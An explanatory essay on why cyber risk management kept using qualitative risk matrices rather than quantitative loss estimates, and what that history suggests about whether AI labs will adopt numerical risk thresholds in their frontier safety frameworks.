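# What the slow uptake of quantitative cyber risk methods predicts for AI lab risk management

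## Risk in words, risk in numbers, and the thresholds AI labs set

Cyber risk management means judging what could go wrong with an organisation's computers and data, and deciding what to do about it. For more than forty years its practitioners have had methods that state a risk as a probability and a sum of money, but most have kept to words such as "high" and to colour-coded charts. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now face a similar choice. Their published policies on catastrophic risk mostly set limits by describing in words what a model can do, while some researchers want limits in numbers. Both fields deal with human attackers, thin data and technology that changes quickly, so the record of cyber risk management is evidence about what AI companies are likely to do.

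### One risk stated three ways

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? They define risk as the full set of answers, which can be in words or numbers. A qualitative estimate uses words or colours. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) describes its result as an adjective, which may call the risk "small" or bigger than some other risk. A quantitative estimate gives a probability or frequency together with a measured amount of harm.

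Suppose a company's security staff expect a serious theft of customer records about once in 20 years, and expect it to cost 2 million dollars.

They can enter this in a risk matrix, also called a heat map, which is a grid of likelihood against severity whose cells carry ratings or colours. The company has to divide each axis into bands. Suppose it calls anything that happens between once in 10 years and once in 100 years "unlikely", and any loss between 1 million and 10 million dollars "major". The theft then falls in the cell for "unlikely" and "major", which the company has coloured amber. The bands matter because bare labels such as "high" or "low" don't give staff enough information to assign a rating accurately or readers enough to understand it, as the New Zealand government's *Using risk scales and matrices* warns.

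Many organisations also number the bands and multiply. If "unlikely" is 2 out of 5 and "major" is 4 out of 5, the theft scores 8. These numbers belong to an ordinal scale, which ranks things without saying how far apart they are. Places in a race are ordinal, because they don't show whether the winner was a second ahead or an hour. Crotty and Daniel (2022) explain in *Cyber threat* that multiplying such numbers has no mathematical basis. For example, a system outage that rates 3 for both likelihood and severity scores 9 and ranks above the theft. If the severity bands are renumbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20, which keeps them in the same order, the theft scores 20 and the outage still scores 9. The ranking has flipped although neither risk has changed. Critics find other faults in the matrix too.

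The company could instead work out an expected annual loss, the yearly frequency of an event times its average cost:

1/20 per year × 2,000,000 dollars = 100,000 dollars per year

The company will lose nothing in most years and 2 million dollars in a bad one. The average annual loss is useful because it is in the same units as the budget. If a new access system costs 30,000 dollars a year and would halve the frequency of thefts, it saves 50,000 dollars a year on average and is worth buying. It would not be worth buying at 80,000 dollars a year, at least on this measure.

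Finally, the staff can state the chance of losing more than a given sum in a year. If every theft costs 2 million dollars and thefts occur independently, the chance of losing more than 1 million dollars in a year is 1 − e^(−0.05), or just under 5 per cent. Losing more than 3 million dollars would require at least two thefts in the same year, a chance of roughly one in 800. A loss exceedance curve plots these chances for every possible sum. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance many security teams follow, includes one in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) for an imaginary organisation with about a 38 per cent chance of losing 5 million dollars or more each year.

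The curve shows how likely very large losses are, which the average does not. Suppose that nine thefts in ten cost 1 million dollars and the tenth costs 11 million. The average theft still costs 2 million dollars, and the expected annual loss is still 100,000. But the company now has about a one-in-200 chance each year of losing more than 10 million dollars, up from practically none.

Analysts usually build such curves by simulation. A computer draws the number of incidents in a year and the cost of each from chosen probability distributions, adds up the losses, and repeats this many thousands of times. The distributions can come from past records or, where records are scarce, from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know the field. Crotty and Daniel point out that any bias in the experts' judgement then carries over into the result. Cyber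 risk quantification is the general name for methods that state cyber risk as probabilities and money.

### Tail losses and risk tolerance

The 11-million-dollar theft is a tail loss, a rare loss far larger than the typical one. Such losses matter a great deal in computer security. The research firm Cyentia, which compiles incident data, found in *IRIS 2025* (2025) that the median loss from an incident had risen fifteenfold, from 190,000 dollars to almost 3 million. It tracked "tail loss" events separately. Its earlier *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* examined incidents that hit several organisations at once and put the median cost of the extreme ones at 90 million dollars.

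Two risks with the same average loss can call for different decisions because their tail losses differ. The three invented risks below each have an expected annual loss of 100,000 dollars.

| Risk | Frequency | Cost each time | Yearly chance of losing over 1 million dollars | Yearly chance of losing over 50 million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen laptops | 50 a year | 2,000 dollars | practically none | practically none |
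| Data theft | once in 20 years | 2 million dollars | about 5% | practically none |
| Destruction of all systems | once in 1,000 years | 100 million dollars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A company with 20 million dollars in reserve can treat the laptops as a line in its budget. The data theft would hurt, but the destruction of its systems would put it out of business, so the company might sensibly pay an insurer well over 100,000 dollars a year to take on that risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe risk-bearing capacity, a standard technique for setting how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability. When the harm falls on the public, there is no balance sheet from which to work out a limit, and people who agree on every number may still disagree about whether many small accidents are better than one disaster.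 Regulators often deal with this by setting more than one limit. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, limits on deaths usually pair several frequencies with several death tolls, which amounts to a loss exceedance curve with deaths in place of dollars.

Risk tolerance is the most risk that an organisation says it will accept. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) gives invented examples. In one, managers at a retailer may permit website outages of up to four hours for no more than 5 per cent of customers. In another, a university accepts that students will lose up to 10 per cent of their laptops, provided that the machines hold no sensitive data. Staff compare each estimated risk with the tolerance. They may accept a risk that is within the limit. Otherwise they reduce it, share it with an insurer or another party,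 or stop the activity. If none of these options brings the risk within the limit at an acceptable cost, NIST also lets managers reconsider the tolerance.

The comparison is clear only if both the risk and the tolerance are stated clearly. If the company tolerates a 1 per cent chance a year of losing more than 10 million dollars, the uneven data theft passes, because its chance of causing a loss that large is half a per cent. But nobody can tell whether an amber cell passes a tolerance of "low", so whoever argues best in the meeting decides.

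### What AI labs set limits on

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over the system. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Much of a typical framework consists of if-then commitments, in which the company promises to add certain protections or hold a model back if tests show that the model has a certain ability.

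A capability threshold is the ability that triggers the response, such as "the model can help a person with no scientific training to make a known biological weapon". A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself, ideally with a probability, such as "the yearly chance that someone uses this model to kill more than 1,000 people stays below one in 100,000". In Koessler and colleagues' version for crime, the likelihood of criminals using a system to do X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The terms are used more loosely in practice. Koessler and colleagues observe that the "risk thresholds" in OpenAI's 2023 framework were limits on capability.

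Testers can measure a capability by setting the model tasks. Getting from there to a risk takes several more facts, including how many people want to do harm, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. A formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), by Anterola, Ball and colleagues, makes the gap easy to see. For each route of attack,

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

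This is the expected annual loss again, with society's losses in place of a company's. The model's contribution is the harm with AI minus the harm without it. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts each year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim 50,000 dollars. The yearly harm is 5 million dollars, and a model that doubles the success rate adds another 5 million. If there are ten times as many attempts, the same model with the same test scores adds 50 million. Anterola and colleagues also scale the harm down when a company restricts access to the model. They allow it to go up when the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards. A capability threshold leaves out factors like the number of attempts and the form of release unless its drafters considered them beforehand.

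Koessler and colleagues still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, after defining risk thresholds and using them to help work out where the capability thresholds should sit. They consider risk thresholds better in principle, because these directly concern harm and allow a company to hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. But they consider present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on alone.

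Older safety-critical industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that, under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Bengio and colleagues find that, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, AI developers' frontier safety frameworks "typically do not use explicit quantitative risk thresholds". Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that the frameworks use capability as a proxy for risk and mainly capture whether a harm is possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a detailed scoring exercise, gave one developer's framework 0 per cent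 on the criterion of stating risk tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability.

### Two explanations for the missing numbers

Computer security has long been in this position. NIST prefers quantitative methods where they are possible, yet describes qualitative ones as the common practice. Crotty and Daniel interviewed 16 senior practitioners in finance, a heavily regulated sector with a great deal to lose. All the interviewees' organisations used a risk matrix, and the interviewees knew its limitations. Some of the firms also used quantitative methods to decide how much capital to set aside for cyber losses.

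One explanation is habit and incentives. Standards promote the matrix, boards find it easy to read, and events can't clearly prove a manager's rating of "medium" wrong. Koessler and colleagues point out that an AI lab has strong incentives to decide after the fact that a risk was acceptable, and that a fixed numerical limit would tempt it to produce low estimates.

The other explanation is that the available numbers were not good enough. Many victims never report attacks, and methods of attack change faster than anyone can collect data on them. A probability derived from such data may be a guess that looks precise, and the practitioners Crotty and Daniel interviewed worried about people following the output without challenging it. The problem may be worse for AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the classical methods of nuclear engineering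 assume analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Analysts cannot do this for general-purpose AI models, because people use them for almost anything.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. If habit and incentives slowed the uptake of numerical methods, better risk models alone would change little. Labs would keep using words, even for risks that someone could estimate fairly well, until a regulator, an insurer or a large customer made them change, perhaps while the estimates were still rough. If poor numbers were the obstacle, labs would adopt numerical thresholds as the estimates improved, starting where the evidence is best. That probably means cyberattacks before biological weapons, since Anterola and colleagues found enough public data to give a rough figure for cyber harm but too little to support one for biology. On this view, a law that required probabilities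 today would mostly produce figures that nobody relied on.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. A firm that hides its breaches to protect its reputation is responding to an incentive, and it leaves everyone else with worse data. Telling the causes apart requires cases in which only one was present: either people ignored accurate figures they were free to use, or they adopted poor figures because someone with power over them insisted.

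## The US government's 1979 formula for computer losses

In July 1978 the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal spending, ordered US federal agencies to analyse the risks to their computer systems. The National Bureau of Standards (1979), later NIST, offered them a method in its *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis*, or FIPS 65. The method expresses computer risk as a sum of money per year. Robert Courtney of IBM had devised it and let the government adapt it. *Automatic Data Processing Risk Assessment* (Reed, 1977) was an earlier interim report on the subject for the Bureau.

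Agencies had to do a risk analysis but did not have to use this method, so the order gave them little reason to prefer a quantitative one. The Bureau thought the techniques were still evolving and feared that a compulsory standard would hold back better ones.

### How the formula works

The Bureau measured all damage in dollars, on the ground that courts use money to compensate people even for mental anguish. An analyst chooses one of eight sizes of loss, from 10 dollars to 100 million, and one of eight frequencies, from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. Each step is about ten times the one before. The loss has an index i from 1 to 8, and the frequency has an index f from 1 to 8. Then:

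loss per event = 10^i dollars

events per year = 10^(f−3) / 3

annual loss exposure = 10^(f+i−3) / 3 dollars

"Annual loss exposure" is the Bureau's name for the expected annual loss. Suppose an agency expects to lose 100,000 dollars once every three years. The loss has index 5 and the frequency has index 3, so the result is 10^5 / 3, or about 33,333 dollars a year. The Bureau also printed a lookup table, which rounds this to 30,000 dollars.

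Each step in an index stands for a known multiple, so adding the indices is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, as with logarithms. The 1-to-5 scores on a risk matrix look similar but are only ordinal. The printed table also resembles a risk matrix, with dollar amounts in the cells instead of colours.

The Bureau considered estimates within a factor of ten accurate enough for most purposes. It saw no significant difference between damage of 110,000 dollars and 145,000, or between 12 events a year and 30. But errors in the estimates of damage and frequency can compound. An event that costs 300,000 dollars and happens once a year rounds to 100,000 dollars once in three years. The formula then gives a loss of 33,333 dollars a year, a ninth of the true figure.

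### What an analyst had to do

An agency started by appointing a team from computer operations, programming, internal audit, physical security and the departments that owned the files. The Bureau warned that the work was tedious and couldn't be hurried, and suggested meeting for only half of each day so that members could keep up with their normal jobs. The team first listed the cost of replacing the agency's equipment, data and buildings, the threats the site faced, and the safeguards it already had.

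The team then filled in a worksheet. Each row was a data file or computer application, and each column was a kind of harm: destruction, alteration, or disclosure of the data, or loss of computer service for a given length of time. In each cell the team entered the two indices and the resulting annual loss. If several events could cause the same harm, the team had to make separate estimates for each event.

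Many events had no records to consult, and for these the Bureau recommended common sense. Its example is a payment system in which staff could change a recipient's address and collect the cheques themselves. If one or two hundred people know about the weakness, the team should expect a theft once in three years. If nearly a thousand know, or if managers tolerate some dishonesty, it should expect one every hundred days. The choice between these rates changes the expected loss tenfold, and it depends on a guess about how many employees know about the weakness and how honest they are.

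Finally, the team compared the yearly cost of each safeguard with the loss it would prevent. In a hypothetical example, one safeguard costs 10,000 dollars a year and saves 24,000 after its cost, while another costs 17,000 and saves 25,000. Because both work against the same threats, an agency that already has the more expensive one gains only 6,000 dollars a year by adding the cheaper one.

This method took a great deal of work. The Bureau accepted that no team could think of every harmful event, so it told teams to go through their files, which were at least finite in number. But the imaginary agency in its main example has 50,000 reels of tape. A real agency with 500 files and six columns on its worksheet would have 3,000 cells with two estimates in each, even before allowing for several causes of the same harm. An appendix lists dozens of further things that can go wrong, from mislabelled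 tapes to operators who drop pieces of metal into a terminal. Agencies also had to repeat the exercise as their equipment and missions changed. *Risk Analysis*, an undated text on computer security, says that multiplying and adding losses in this way usually produces "a sea of numbers that loses all real meaning".

### Rival models and gridlock

FIPS 65 had competitors from the start. In June 1980, the contractor System Development Corporation (1980) compared it with methods from the Air Force and the Department of Agriculture, and with a security checklist, to see what would suit the Navy. As personal computers spread in the 1980s, vendors sold programs that did the calculations. Many came without a description of the underlying model, so buyers could not easily compare them. NIST and the National Security Agency began work on a common framework and brought the model builders together in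 two workshops. NIST also ran a laboratory with the National Computer Security Center, where staff reviewed the programs and wrote NIST's advice on choosing one.

*How Much Is Enough?* (Soo Hoo, 2000) gives the best-known diagnosis of what went wrong. The first generation of modellers had a "binary view of security", in which a system is either secure or it isn't, and this led them into endless assessment, disagreement and gridlock. If a system counts as secure only when every threat has been addressed, a team can never stop adding threats. A second generation of methods, which did without numbers, was developed to get organisations to accept and use the tools at all. The risk matrix is the most familiar of these.

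On this account, people retreated from numbers partly because the first methods took too much labour and caused too many arguments, as well as because of habit and poor data. Procedures that took less work could have helped even with the same data.

In a later article with the same title, Soo Hoo also objects that an annual average conceals rare disasters. He notes that the formula never became a formal standard, though many model builders treated it as one. Several methods in the 1988 workshop proceedings use it, as did commercial software on sale when he wrote, in about 2002. At that time, he still described common standards and systematic data collection as future developments.

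Teachers still use the formula. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a university textbook, calculates the loss per event by multiplying the asset's value by the share of it that an incident would destroy. If an incident would destroy half the value of a 200,000-dollar asset and happens once every three years, the expected loss is again about 33,333 dollars a year.

### The case against measuring security risk

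Donn Parker, a pioneer of research on computer crime, thought this whole approach was mistaken. In *Risks of Risk-Based Security*, Parker (2007) allows that a company can calculate the return on protection against frequent losses such as virus attacks, because it has experience of them. He sees the problem in rare and serious threats such as fraud, espionage and sabotage, which depend on unknown enemies whose skills and motives the defender can't observe.

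Parker's main objection is to multiplying frequency by impact, because the two depend on each other in ways nobody knows. A thief who learns that a system holds something valuable, for example, may attack it more often. Attackers who find one route closed often try another, so reducing one risk can increase a second. The Bureau had told teams not to let their safeguards make other threats more frequent, but it gave them no way to calculate the effect. The size of a weakness also does not predict the size of the loss. Parker's example is Barings Bank, which collapsed because one branch in Singapore had not divided certain duties between different people.

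Parker also argues that victims keep their losses confidential, which leaves too little valid data, and that firms keep their risk assessments confidential too, so nobody can show that the assessments work. Chuvakin's *Donn Parker's "Risks of Risk-Based Security" Summarized* (2009) notes that Parker also blames risk thinking for many of the field's problems, because it makes it too easy for managers to accept a weakness in exchange for some other benefit. TaoSecurity's *Risk-Based Security is the Emperor's New Clothes* (2006) quotes an earlier Parker article about a security chief who said he did risk assessment "backwards". He started from what he already knew, and numbers produced that way can defend a decision but can't improve it.

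Parker's remedy was diligence, which meant that an organisation should obey the law, use well-known controls and do better than others in similar circumstances. Parker's argument does not support the risk matrix, because Parker also considers people "notoriously bad" at qualitative risk assessment.

The difficulty with this remedy is that someone has to decide which controls are enough. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why I'm Skeptical of "Due Diligence" Based Security* (2010) argues that if risk management is infeasible, security based on diligence has problems too. John McCumber's *The End of Risk Analysis?* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2008) makes a related point about a proposal that a firm could justify buying a firewall by noting that all four of its competitors had one. If every firm followed this advice, each would be waiting for the others to move, so copying works only if somebody has already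 judged the control on its merits.

Rich (2010), in *FireStarter*, objects more narrowly, accepting the annual loss formula for stolen laptops but calling it worthless for most of information security because there is no way to measure what information is worth. A laptop has a price, but a stolen design may cost its owner nothing or the whole business, depending on who has it and what they do with it.

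*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed much of the work published between 1981 and 2008 that tried to represent security in numbers. It classified the work by its view of security, what it tried to quantify, what it assumed and how the methods had been checked. For most methods, it was "strikingly unclear" whether they were valid. Researchers had seldom compared them with one another or with data from systems in use. They had also borrowed many assumptions from fields such as economics and reliability theory without good evidence that these held for security. Reliability theory, for example, was developed for parts that fail by accident, while an attacker looks for the part whose failure does the most damage.

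Verendel found a lack of evidence for these models, not proof that they fail. He said he was not rejecting quantification as an idea, and he surveyed only quantitative methods, so his findings can't show that qualitative methods do better. They do undermine claims that the models were proven, after almost three decades of work. In the comments on a blog post about the survey, one reader reported asking researchers why they did not test their models. Some said they had chosen a method their colleagues already accepted, and others said they had left the testing to someone else. If those answers are typical, research incentives partly explain the lack of evidence.

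### What a rough number can decide

In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (2010), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack replied that Verendel had set too strict a test by asking whether numbers could represent security correctly. Nobody can represent health correctly in numbers either, but many aspects of it are worth measuring. Shostack preferred to ask whether measurement makes security less bad.

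A rough estimate is useful for choosing between options only if they differ by more than its likely error. In an example from FIPS 65, an imaginary agency keeps some budget and planning files online all day although staff hardly ever use them. The worksheet puts the exposure at several million dollars. The agency could avoid it by making the files available only on a schedule or on request, for little more than the cost of reviewing what the system needs to do. The change would be worth making even if the estimate were ten times too high, and managers could not have learned that from a rating of "high". But estimates this rough can't show which is better of the two safeguards that save 24,000 and 25,000 dollars.

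Soo Hoo argues that managers will adopt some policy whatever the state of the data, even if the policy is to do nothing, and that any policy rests on assumptions about likelihood and cost. A model makes those assumptions explicit, so colleagues can dispute them. To avoid the old gridlock, he proposed starting with a simple model, stating uncertain quantities as ranges of probability, and adding detail only where the analysis showed it was needed.

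In his own trial, he used publicly available figures and found that the reported risks justified only the cheapest extra safeguards. He called this conclusion very weak, since many experts believed that the figures understated computer crime. A manager who saw the result without that warning might have cut security because victims had not reported crimes. In the thesis *Some Problems in Quantified Security*, Verendel also worries that people do not always handle numbers rationally and may make poor security decisions even when the risks are quantified.

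Soo Hoo expected the methods without numbers to be temporary. He thought insurers would build up tables of claims and competition would punish firms that spent too much or too little on security. He also expected courts to add pressure by applying Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the injury times its severity. Quantitative methods did return, most prominently with FAIR, but two decades after Soo Hoo wrote, the finance firms that Crotty and Daniel studied still relied on the risk matrix.

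## The risk matrix: what is wrong with it and why it survived

Those firms were relying on a tool whose mathematical faults had been published more than a decade earlier. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) compared the ratings in a matrix with the quantity they are supposed to represent, frequency multiplied by severity. Organisations were using matrices in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, but Cox found little rigorous research on whether this improved decisions.

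### What a grid can and cannot rank

For example, a risk matrix might score frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and divide each scale at 0.5. It would rate a hazard low if both scores are below 0.5, high if both are above 0.5, and medium otherwise.

The grid cannot rank two hazards in the same cell, and it can rank a medium hazard above a low one that has a larger product of frequency and severity. A hazard with frequency 0.9 and severity 0.1 is medium and has a product of 0.09, while one at 0.4 on both scales is low and has a product of 0.16. Only a high hazard and a low hazard are sure to be in the right order, because every product in the high cell is above 0.25 and every product in the low cell is below it. If hazards are spread evenly across the grid, one in eight pairs consists of a high hazard and a low one. Cox finds that typical matrices correctly and unambiguously rank only a small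 fraction of random pairs, for example less than 10 per cent.

This test is strict. The pairs that fail it are either ties or uncertain, and the matrix ranks many of the uncertain ones correctly, so failing the test doesn't mean that nine rankings in ten are wrong. If hazards are spread evenly across the small grid, a medium hazard has a larger product than a low one about 83 per cent of the time.

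Cox calls it range compression when a matrix gives very different risks the same rating. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example of Cox's in which range compression reverses a ranking. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882C, both arguably belong in the top frequency band, so only severity separates them. The one-ounce leak is therefore rated medium and the ten-pound leak high, even though the one-ounce leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

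Cox adds that managers can't use ratings to divide a budget effectively. A rating of "high" doesn't show how much risk a safeguard would remove for its price. Two people may also give the same risk opposite ratings, because each has to judge how severe an uncertain outcome would be.

### When a coin toss does better

Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Keep the same grid, and suppose that every hazard lies on the line

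frequency = 0.75 − severity

| Frequency | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | medium |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | medium |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | low |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | medium |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | medium |

Every hazard rated medium on this line is a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. Frequency and severity always add up to 0.75 here, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. A hazard is rated medium only when one of the two numbers passes 0.5, which forces the other below 0.25 and their product below 0.125. The product for every low hazard is above 0.125. Dealing with a medium hazard before a low one is therefore always wrong, whereas choosing by coin toss would be right half the time.

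The assumption is quite narrow. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, give the general form of the line as frequency = z − severity. The complete reversal occurs only if z is between 0.5 and 1. If z is smaller, every hazard on the line is rated low. If it is larger, the middle of the line passes through the high cell and the ranking is correct. With z at 1.2, for example, a hazard at 0.6 on both scales is rated high and has a product of 0.36, while one at 0.9 on one scale and 0.3 on the other is rated medium and has a product of 0.27. So a negative correlation alone does not make a matrix worse than chance.

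Some negative correlation is likely in practice, however. Vatanpour and colleagues expect it in many if not most uses of the matrix, because risk managers have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. They tested the problem on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian frequencies from 1987 to 1996 and severity bands adapted from the British National Health Service (NHS). The correlation was strongly negative, at −0.81. Range compression was obvious, since the risks rated low differed by a factor of a thousand. But none of the 12 infections showed the reversal. The researchers found it only after generating four imaginary hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium, although their calculated risk was far below that of a common, mild virus rated low. The researchers concluded that Cox was right in theory but that the problem's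 practical scope was limited, at least for these data. Their severity figures were judgements, which weakens the test.

All of these results assume that the true size of a risk is its frequency times its severity. A company worried about tail losses may deliberately rank a rare disaster higher than its expected loss would justify, so some apparent reversals in its matrix may not be errors. Concern about tail losses can't justify the top two rows of the table, where frequent and minor hazards outrank larger ones.

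### The few colourings that work

Better colouring removes some of the errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains why it can't remove them all. Hazards with the same product of likelihood and impact lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid, but the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical. As a result, some cells will always contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours do.

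Cox therefore sets three weaker conditions. Every red hazard should be larger than every green one, a small increase in frequency and severity should not move a hazard directly from green to red, and equal risks at the two extremes should share a colour as far as possible. For a three-by-three matrix in three colours, the only pattern that meets these conditions has green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow elsewhere. A four-by-four matrix also has only one valid pattern, with four red cells in the top right corner.

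If likelihood runs up the side, Cox's rules require the bottom row to be green, including the corner that holds the worst catastrophes. A hazard near the bottom edge has a frequency close to zero, so the product of its frequency and severity is tiny however severe it is. An organisation that worries about tail losses will want to colour that corner red, but doing so breaks the rules. RDaSH's *Risk Matrix* (2023), from an NHS trust in England, illustrates the difficulty. Staff score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A "rare" event in the worst consequence band scores 5, a moderate risk, while an event in the middle of both scales scores 9, a high risk.

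### Thirty matrices from the oil industry

Published matrices seldom follow Cox's rules. For *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a library of petroleum engineering papers and found 407 from 2000 onwards that mentioned risk matrices. Of these, 68 both promoted them as best practice and showed an example. Removing repeated examples left 30 papers. Every paper's matrix broke at least one of the rules, and eight were coloured in a way that can put a smaller expected loss in red and a larger one in yellow.

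Thomas and colleagues' main example is a drilling case that an industry magazine had presented as typical. It concerns three things that can go wrong when a well loses drilling fluid. The costs below are midpoints they chose. They had to assume a figure for a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas, because its cost band has no upper limit.

| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Expected loss | Matrix score |
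|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of fluid | 40% | 3 million dollars | 1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Well-control problem | 10% | 12.5 million dollars | 1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Blowout | 5% | 50 million dollars | 2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 |

The scores rank the three outcomes in the reverse order of their expected losses. The top cost band starts at $20 million, so a disaster on the scale of BP's Macondo blowout, which cost about $50 billion, would score no higher than a $21 million loss. The ranking also depends on whether a company gives the worst outcome the highest number or the lowest. Five of the 30 papers gave it the lowest, and if the drilling team did the same, the blowout would move from last to first of the three.

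Two habits made the scales even coarser. In the six papers with enough data to check, 83 per cent of the probability scores were in the middle bands, which suggests that people avoid the extremes. The papers also defined the same words differently. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another.

This is strong evidence that the industry's matrices were badly built. It doesn't show that companies made worse decisions with them than without them, because the survey covered published examples, not drilling records. Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve risk decisions, but they accept that using one may be better than doing nothing.

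### How people read a matrix

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested readers on matrices based on the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public account of the main threats to the country. The register has five bands of likelihood, each five times as likely as the one below, but the 2017 edition labelled its axes 1, 2, 3 and so on. A reader who reads these labels as a linear scale will badly underestimate how much more likely the top band is than the bottom one.

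In the first experiment, 1,426 people, chosen to match the UK population by age and sex, answered questions about imaginary flood risks. Each person saw either a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. Eight questions tested whether people could find basic information, such as how likely risk A was. Another 18 required comparisons, such as judging which of two risks a council had reduced more.

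People with the standard matrix averaged 6.8 out of 8 on the basic questions but only 7.6 out of 18 on the comparisons. People with only the text averaged 7.2 on the comparisons, a difference that could easily be chance. Only people with the matrix with growing cells did reliably better than those with text, and the margin was small.

The second experiment tested new labels on 1,273 new participants. Half saw the labels 1 to 5, and the others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show that each level is five times the one before. The average comparison score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. The improvement remained when the researchers removed questions that asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which the new labels made very easy to answer. Readers scored highest, at 11.1, with a grid that combined the new labels, growing cells and explanations printed along the axes. But one group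 that saw text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.9, so most of the gain came from the new labels and the grid added little.

These were members of the public looking at one or two risks at a time, and people who already knew matrices did comparatively well with the standard version. But professional experience may not solve the problem. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey by Menge and colleagues in which 56 per cent of ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes, compared with 93 per cent for ordinary graphs.

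Colour causes a separate problem. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Which risk should I fix?* that people preferred to spend effort on moving a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people, who are most likely to use matrices at work, showed this bias most. A manager who follows it may move a hazard just across a boundary and pass over a larger reduction within a single colour. The researchers advise leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

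### Why organisations kept it

The best-documented reason the risk matrix survived is that standards recommended it. Cox reports that MIL-STD-882C and a 1999 joint Australian and New Zealand standard encouraged many organisations and consultants to adopt it. In the oil industry, the American Petroleum Institute, the Norwegian standards body NORSOK and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) all recommend matrices. ISO describes the matrix as "strongly applicable" to identifying and analysing risks. It also warns, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, that use is "very subjective", that ratings vary considerably between raters, and that nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one. A company can therefore take these warnings into account and still use a matrix, as the standard recommends.

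Computer security inherited this arrangement. Crotty and Daniel list nine security risk tools based on ISO's general risk management standard, and most of them use a matrix. None of these sources measures how many organisations would have chosen a matrix without the standards. Standards committees often write down what their members already do, so the standards probably reflected existing use of the matrix as well as spreading it.

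A team can also draw a matrix in minutes and explain it to a board. The alternative in computer security had been worksheets with thousands of estimates. In *The risk of using risk matrices*, an earlier thesis on the same survey, Thomas (2013) observes that a matrix can look authoritative and rigorous. Crotty and Daniel also found that organisations cite a lack of data and resources among their reasons for using qualitative methods.

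The matrix survived in some fields partly because people didn't know its flaws. Thomas and colleagues found no paper in the petroleum library that documented the pitfalls, and Vatanpour and colleagues saw little practical response to Cox's critique in public health. But ignorance can't explain why finance firms kept using the matrix, because their security staff knew its limitations. Crotty and Daniel's interviewees complained of a "sea of green" that hid the risk created by many small exceptions to security policy, yet their firms made little effort to explain the matrix's limits to the executives who relied on it.

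Poor data can't account for all of this. If the bands already rise in fivefold steps, relabelling the axes 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 requires no new data. Choosing a consistent colouring doesn't either, yet the oil companies' papers still got the colours wrong. RDaSH tells staff to base the likelihood score on frequency whenever they can identify one, but they then discard that usable number for a digit from 1 to 5. These cases point to habit and incentives more than missing data, though only for risks that people can count. We can infer little from them about rare attacks, for which there may be no frequency to discard.

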